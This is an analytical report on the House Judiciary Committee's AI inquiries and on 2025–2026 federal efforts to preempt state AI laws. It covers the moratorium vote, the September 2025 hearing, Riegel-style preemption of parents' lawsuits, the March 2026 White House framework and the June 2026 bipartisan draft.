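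Jordan's subpoena to OpenAI brought an AI developer into the part of the inquiry that concerns foreign regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports Jordan's concern that rules in the European Union, Britain and Brazil could limit what Americans say on AI platforms. MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) cites a more specific reason, ChatGPT's status as a "very large online platform" under the EU's Digital Services Act. That law requires the largest online services to assess and reduce certain risks, including risks to elections and public debate.

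The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) describes the March 2026 letters as reminders to companies that the existing subpoenas still applied. Jordan was reacting to a press report that EU officials had moved to an encrypted app with disappearing messages. In its letter to TikTok, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) insisted that the company preserve those messages too. OpenAI and xAI were among the ten recipients, but the letters did not open a new line of inquiry into AI models. xAI had bought X in 2025, and X was on the original list of subpoenas while xAI was not, so the letter to xAI was probably more about the social network than about xAI's chatbot, Grok.

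### What the inquiry found about AI models

The committee has published a lot of evidence about social media but very little about AI models. Its most detailed recent report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), draws on thousands of company documents obtained under the subpoenas. The report's main findings are about how EU officials influenced platforms' rules on COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and elections.

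Some of this evidence is strong. In a 2023 email about the EU's supposedly voluntary code on disinformation, Google employees wrote that the company did not "really have a choice" about joining meetings. In a March 2024 document, TikTok attributed changes to its worldwide content rules mainly to the Digital Services Act. These documents show companies responding to government pressure, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had struggled to prove. They also give the committee decent evidence that companies can be pressured into commitments described as voluntary. But the EU was about to gain the power to fine platforms up to 6% of their global revenue, and the White House commitments were not backed by any comparable penalty.

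The code's signatories also had a subgroup on generative AI, one of several in which the committee thinks EU officials encouraged censorship. That does not show that an official changed what an AI model told Americans. In written testimony to the committee, Lorcan Price pointed to the EU's January 2026 investigation of Grok, which does concern an AI model. But the EU had announced that investigation itself, and it was largely about sexual deepfakes, a harm that Congress had also legislated against.

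The committee does not appear to have published any findings from the March 2025 requests. Its *Reports* page, which has entries running to July 2026, lists no report devoted to AI censorship after December 2024. The page is incomplete and could omit one, but a document showing that the Biden administration had forced a developer to change its model would have been a major success for Jordan. The absence of such a document suggests that the committee had not found one, or at least not one it could publish.

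Republicans can point to results from the older inquiry. In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Jordan that the Biden administration had pressured the company to remove COVID-19 posts, including satire. He regretted not resisting more openly but wrote that the final decisions were Meta's. The committee also takes some credit for the closure of an advertising alliance that month. It had accused the alliance of boycotting conservative media, but X had also sued the alliance days before it closed. Jordan's investigations can embarrass companies and their partners, but there is no similar example involving an AI model.

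Committee Democrats have mostly attacked the inquiry as selective. At a February 2025 hearing, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2025), Mary Gay Scanlon of Pennsylvania submitted material on the Trump administration's conduct, including an article about the first Trump White House asking Twitter to remove a celebrity's insulting post and an Associated Press statement about losing access to the Oval Office. The objection to the committee's choice of targets is fair, but it does not answer the charge against Biden, since both administrations could have behaved badly.

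### Influence on the White House

President Trump adopted several policies that resemble the committee's recommendations. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that the committee influenced them, because many Republicans already held the same views. A citation, distinctive shared wording or a person who worked on both the policies and the recommendations would be good evidence.

The best-known policy is the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means models must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into contracts.

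The order does not cite the committee, and no public evidence links the committee's staff to it. One of its main examples is an image generator that changed the race of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The generator was Google's Gemini, which caused a public controversy in February 2024, ten months before the staff report. Republicans had also already attacked Biden's AI policy in their July 2024 platform for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser when the order came out, had been criticizing "woke AI" since the Gemini episode, and reportedly credited the conservative activist Christopher Rufo with help on the order.

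The order is also hard to reconcile with the committee's own principle. The staff report recommended that the government leave companies' decisions about bias alone, while the order uses federal contracts to reward a particular idea of neutrality. Its defenders can reply that any customer may choose what to buy, and the order itself advises caution about regulating models sold to private customers. But a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government, so the contract terms could change what chatbots say to everyone else. The Democrats' complaint about selectivity is stronger in this case than it was in February.

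The AI Action Plan, released the same day, matches the staff report more closely. It tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidelines on AI risk. The 2023 commitments had named those guidelines as an example of the standards companies should share, and the staff report had objected to this sort of federal guidance on misinformation. But the plan does not cite the report, and the White House received more than 10,000 public comments while preparing the plan. The administration was also removing diversity language from most areas of federal policy, so it would probably have made this change without Jordan.

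The evidence that the committee had some influence is stronger for research funding. In April 2025 NSF announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if the results could be used to restrict protected speech, and it canceled many grants. The subcommittee had attacked these NSF projects by name 14 months earlier. NSF attributed the change to an order on free speech that Trump signed on his first day back in office. The subcommittee's work plausibly helped make the grants a target, but the published record does not prove it.

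The speech provisions of the White House's March 2026 framework, which also proposed overriding many state AI laws, come closest to the committee's argument. In them, the White House asks Congress to stop federal officials from coercing AI companies into changing content for political reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress when officials try. In 2023, Hageman had introduced a bill to let people sue federal officials who violate their First Amendment rights. The framework cites neither that bill nor the staff report.

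Other Republicans had been making the same case. A Senate Commerce Committee report warned that officials who had censored social media were turning to AI, and recommended legislation on agencies' contacts with private companies. The House panel's work circulated among people who shared its views. For example, the journalist Ben Weingarten cited its final report when testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Weingarten, 2025), which shows that it influenced a witness but not that it influenced the White House.

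The framework leaves the next step to Congress. A new right to sue federal officials would fall well within the House Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction, so Jordan could have turned the inquiry's central argument into a bill and held a vote on it. Congress had not enacted such a right for AI users by early December 2026.

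## The push to override state AI laws

House Republicans began trying to override state AI laws in May 2025, ten months before the March 2026 framework. The Judiciary Committee can claim jurisdiction over part of this subject, but people outside the committee led almost every attempt.

| Step | Who led it | House Judiciary's part |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, May to July 2025 | Energy and Commerce; Ted Cruz in the Senate | None known beyond members' floor votes |
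| Hearing on state AI laws, September 2025 | Darrell Issa | Held the hearing; Issa argued for a national law |
| Defense bill, November to December 2025 | Steve Scalise and David Sacks | None known |
| Executive order, December 2025 | White House | None known |
| National framework, March 2026 | White House | Jordan endorsed it |
| Three-year limit on state laws, June 2026 | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | None known, though one Democratic member reportedly resisted the terms |

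### The ten-year moratorium

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, introduced the moratorium as part of the 2025 budget bill. The law firm DLA Piper quotes a version that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems for ten years. It also covered automated decision systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

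States could still have enforced laws that make AI easier to deploy, and the House later added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties. A state could therefore have prosecuted someone for making an illegal sexual deepfake, but it probably could not have made employers check their hiring software for bias. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identified Colorado's AI Act, which singles out "high-risk" systems, as a likely target.

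Energy and Commerce voted 29 to 24 to advance the moratorium, and the House passed the budget bill containing it 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, was surprised that the moratorium got so far. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he calls it "a messaging amendment" that its supporters had not expected to clear the committee.

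The budget bill was attractive because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Senate's Byrd rule restricts provisions in such bills that have little to do with the budget. The Markup (2025) reported that Republicans might get around the rule by linking the moratorium to a $500 million plan for AI in federal agencies.

The moratorium failed because Republican as well as Democratic senators opposed it. Marsha Blackburn objected that it would undermine state protections, including a Tennessee law protecting artists' voices, before Congress had replaced them. She and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. The deal collapsed during the final votes, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina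 voted to keep it.

Fewer senators oppose preemption in general than that margin suggests. Even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after the deal failed.

There is no public evidence that Jordan or Issa helped write the moratorium or campaigned for it. Both voted for the budget bill, as nearly every House Republican did, but the bill was mostly about taxes and spending. Judiciary wrote its own part of the bill, which was mainly about immigration and did not cover AI.

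### Issa's case for a national law

Issa's subcommittee took up the issue on September 18, 2025, 11 weeks after the Senate vote. In *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, Issa warned that about a thousand pieces of state legislation could leave AI companies with a "patchwork" of conflicting rules. He argued that companies would put less effort into a product if they were unsure whether they could release it nationwide, and that the United States could lose its lead over China. He wanted light federal regulation, similar to how Congress treated the internet in the 1990s.

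The figure of a thousand is a weak argument because Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the same number for pending bills, and most bills never become law. Issa had a stronger argument about his own state, California, whose market is so large that one strict law there could affect products everywhere.

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, developed this second argument by comparing AI with pork. In 2023, the Supreme Court allowed California to restrict sales of pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. Farmers can build separate pens for pigs they sell in California, but Frazier said that training a second advanced AI model for one state would cost about a billion dollars. A developer would probably train one model to California's standard, and people in Texas would get it too.

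Frazier would therefore let states regulate how people use AI, such as in schools or hospitals, but leave the regulation of model development to the federal government. This distinction is useful but hard to apply to a chatbot. Frazier objected to a California bill that would make companion chatbots favor factual accuracy over a child's preferences, and asked who would decide whether Santa is real for a seven-year-old. The bill concerns children's use of a product, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

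*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025) recommends a more detailed plan, in which Congress would override state rules on the most advanced models and leave their safety to NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan would also stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection, and could regulate AI in policing, education and elections. Thierer noted that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a moratorium even though his state had passed one of the best-known AI laws.

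David Bray of the Stimson Center, a policy research group, said less about preemption. He recommended updating existing sector-specific laws, such as those on health privacy, because the same technology can carry different risks in different uses. That is an argument against any sweeping AI statute, state or federal.

### Objections from Richards and Raskin

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, called broad preemption "reckless". He argued that Congress should not stop states from responding to AI's harms, because nobody can predict them all. He pointed out that states had passed laws on data breaches and website privacy policies when Congress had not. In his view, these laws helped technology companies by making customers willing to trust them with their credit card numbers.

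Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked Richards how a company could release one model if 17 states each demanded different tests and disclosures. Richards conceded that this would be very challenging. He said he would welcome a reasonable federal AI statute that displaced state law, and that he objected only to broad preemption.

Jamie Raskin replied to Issa that a patchwork of state laws is how federalism works. Congress eventually passed national laws on child labor and clean water, but it did not first abolish the states' laws and leave nothing in their place. In *Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement at Hearing on Federal Preemption*, Raskin (2025) also cited a letter from 17 Republican governors against the moratorium. He was open to a national law but did not want a "legislative vacuum" before Congress agreed on one.

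When Raskin asked whether Congress had ever barred state laws while still deciding what to do, Richards could not think of an example. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 comes fairly close. According to StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*, Thierer offered it as a model because it stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress did not need to create a federal tax to replace them. But a pause on one type of tax is much narrower than a ten-year pause on most AI regulation.

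Issa did not defend a moratorium on its own, and he agreed with Zoe Lofgren that preemption "without a solution" would not be well received. Neither Richards nor Raskin opposed all preemption, so by the end of the hearing the main disagreement was over how much state law a federal statute should replace.

### What preemption could do to a parent's lawsuit

Much of the law that lets people sue over a dangerous product is common law, which judges develop through court decisions. Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that Congress could remove these common-law claims without meaning to, a risk that most discussion of state AI laws overlooks.

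His example was *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about a catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The patient sued the manufacturer for negligence under New York common law, but a federal statute barred states from imposing "requirements" for device safety that differed from federal ones. The Court held that common-law duties count as requirements, because a jury that awards damages is in effect telling the manufacturer to change the product. The patient lost because federal regulators had specifically approved the device.

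Megan Garcia, who attended Issa's hearing, was suing Character Technologies and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Johnson said one of Character Technologies' chatbots had sent Sewell sexual messages before he died by suicide. Suppose Congress barred states from imposing any requirement on chatbots beyond a federal testing standard, and a parent in Garcia's position then sued for negligence.

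She would argue that the company had a duty to take reasonable care, perhaps by blocking sexual messages to children. The company would answer that this duty is a state requirement beyond the federal standard. A judge who followed *Riegel* could dismiss her case before a jury heard it. She might have no federal claim to bring instead, even if the federal standard did not cover children's safety.

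Johnson was right about the risk, but it depends heavily on the moratorium's wording. The 2025 moratorium referred to a "law or regulation", not a "requirement". In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court decided that similar wording in a boat safety statute did not cover common-law claims. According to IAPP, Obernolte also said states could keep enforcing consumer laws that did not target AI. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggests that courts might apply an ambiguous moratorium only to laws directly about AI.

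Garcia's negligence claim would therefore probably have survived the moratorium. But Richards warned that companies would raise preemption as a defense in every case, making lawsuits slower and more expensive even when the defense failed.

Congress can reduce this risk by exempting common-law claims in the statute. Johnson accepted that this could work. Frazier told Issa that common law survives unless Congress clearly removes it, but that is too optimistic under *Riegel* when a statute uses the word "requirement". Issa still concluded that any bill should protect these claims, and told the families at the hearing that a new law should "in no way" stop their lawsuits.

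Thierer's written statement cites the medical device clause from *Riegel* as a precedent for national rules. Copying that clause into an AI law could block many lawsuits against AI companies, although Thierer told the subcommittee that he expected such lawsuits to continue.

An exemption for common law would not protect everything a parent might rely on. It might not preserve a state statute requiring chatbots to detect suicidal messages, for example. The Supreme Court also held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that even an explicit exemption does not save a claim that conflicts with a federal safety rule. If a federal agency deliberately let companies choose among several safeguards, a company could argue that a jury should not hold it liable for choosing one of them.

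### Preemption bills from committee members

At least one member of Issa's subcommittee, Washington Republican Michael Baumgartner, had already introduced a preemption bill in September 2025. His American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, H.R. 5388, combined a national AI strategy with a temporary moratorium on state AI laws. Judiciary does not appear to have voted on it.

Issa mentioned a different bill at the hearing, PADRA, which deals with digital replicas. He said it had bipartisan support and he hoped to advance it. But it would not create the national AI framework that most of the hearing was about. Issa's argument for preemption therefore did not lead to a committee bill, despite the markups he had promised.

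### The defense bill and the executive order

House leaders tried again two months later without going through the Judiciary Committee. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, led an effort to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so sponsors often try to attach proposals that would struggle to pass on their own.

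Several Republican senators opposed the idea, including Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, and negotiators left it out. In a letter to House leaders published the next day, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat on Judiciary, warned that a broad moratorium would eliminate state and local protections for women and girls against AI-facilitated abuse (Office of Rep. Ross, 2025). The letter is evidence of opposition within the committee, but it came after Scalise's concession.

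Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, he told federal officials to identify state AI laws that were too burdensome and to set up a Justice Department group to challenge some of them in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so he also told officials, including White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, to recommend a federal statute.

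The order listed areas that states should keep regulating, including child safety, data center infrastructure and their own purchases of AI. Obernolte praised this list because it gave states some assurance that they would still have a role. Jordan's committee oversees the Justice Department and could have examined its plans to sue states, but no public evidence shows that the committee helped design the order.

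Jordan was still noncommittal in early February 2026. A staff member had just advised him that the committee should do more on AI. Jordan told a reporter, "I don’t know about moving anything, but we’re definitely talking about AI" (*The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI*, 2026).

### Jordan's endorsement of the March framework

The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI, particularly laws on developing models, but to preserve general state laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers. Its recommendations were much closer to what Thierer and Frazier had recommended than to the 2025 moratorium.

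Crediting the hearing for that change would be a mistake. Thierer and Frazier had been publishing similar arguments for months, and Thierer's statement cites a 2024 article calling for Congress to preempt state AI safety laws. The 99-to-1 vote had also given the White House an obvious reason to narrow its proposal.

Jordan endorsed the framework the same day in a joint statement with Speaker Johnson, Scalise, Guthrie and Brian Babin, the Science Committee chair. In *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026), they promise to work with Democrats to enact a national framework. The statement is the clearest evidence that Jordan supported the policy. His inclusion with the other two chairs also suggests that House leaders expected Judiciary to handle part of any bill.

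But the endorsement committed Jordan to very little. The statement does not mention state laws, name a bill or set a deadline for a markup. The committee did not vote on it, so it records his position but not necessarily that of the other Republican members.

### The three-year limit in the June 2026 draft

On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on Energy and Commerce, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Neither sits on the Judiciary Committee. The draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address catastrophic risks and disclose information about them.

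Trahan had opposed the 2025 moratorium. At a hearing that May, she agreed that a patchwork of state rules was bad for business and consumers, but argued that a moratorium would give Congress less reason to write a federal law, Privacy Daily (2025) reported. The new draft partly answered her objection by pairing preemption with federal duties and ending the preemption after three years. IAPP noted that the draft seemed to leave states free to regulate how people use AI. For example, a state could limit a school's use of chatbots but could not tell OpenAI how to train the underlying model.

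This bill would also have raised fines for some kinds of fraud, so Judiciary would probably have had a claim to part of it. However, the committee's most visible connection to the draft was Lieu's reported objection to its preemption terms during negotiations. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

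The White House was already negotiating separately with senators. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 8 that a rival package would combine preemption with children's safety rules and the NO FAKES Act, and that the Obernolte and Trahan draft was unlikely to be the main bill. The package offered Blackburn something she wanted in exchange for preemption, but it also depended partly on a proposal whose House version was still in Jordan's committee.

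On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's audit and transparency rules for developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Media* page of the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte lists six initial sponsors, none of whom sits on the Judiciary Committee.

By early December, the main proposals had moved away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals for regulating the most advanced models, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws in general.

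### Democratic control in 2027

Democrats won the House in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Jordan will then lose the chair, and Raskin is in line to replace him. House Republicans usually limit their committee leaders to three terms, so Jordan would probably need a waiver even to remain the committee's senior Republican. Issa will lose control of the AI subcommittee, where Johnson is the senior Democrat.

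The committee is therefore unlikely to approve anything like the 2025 moratorium. It could still support a narrower override, since Raskin said he was open to a national law and Johnson mainly demanded an exemption for common-law claims. Republicans who want preemption would probably have to accept federal safety rules and the right of people like Garcia to sue.

Raskin will also gain most of the powers that Jordan has used for investigations. He could subpoena AI companies about harm to children, or ask the Justice Department for records of its plans to challenge state laws. He could also schedule the votes that Issa never got, once sponsors reintroduce their bills. Democrats will control the Senate too, but most bills there will need some Republican votes, and Trump can veto anything that passes.
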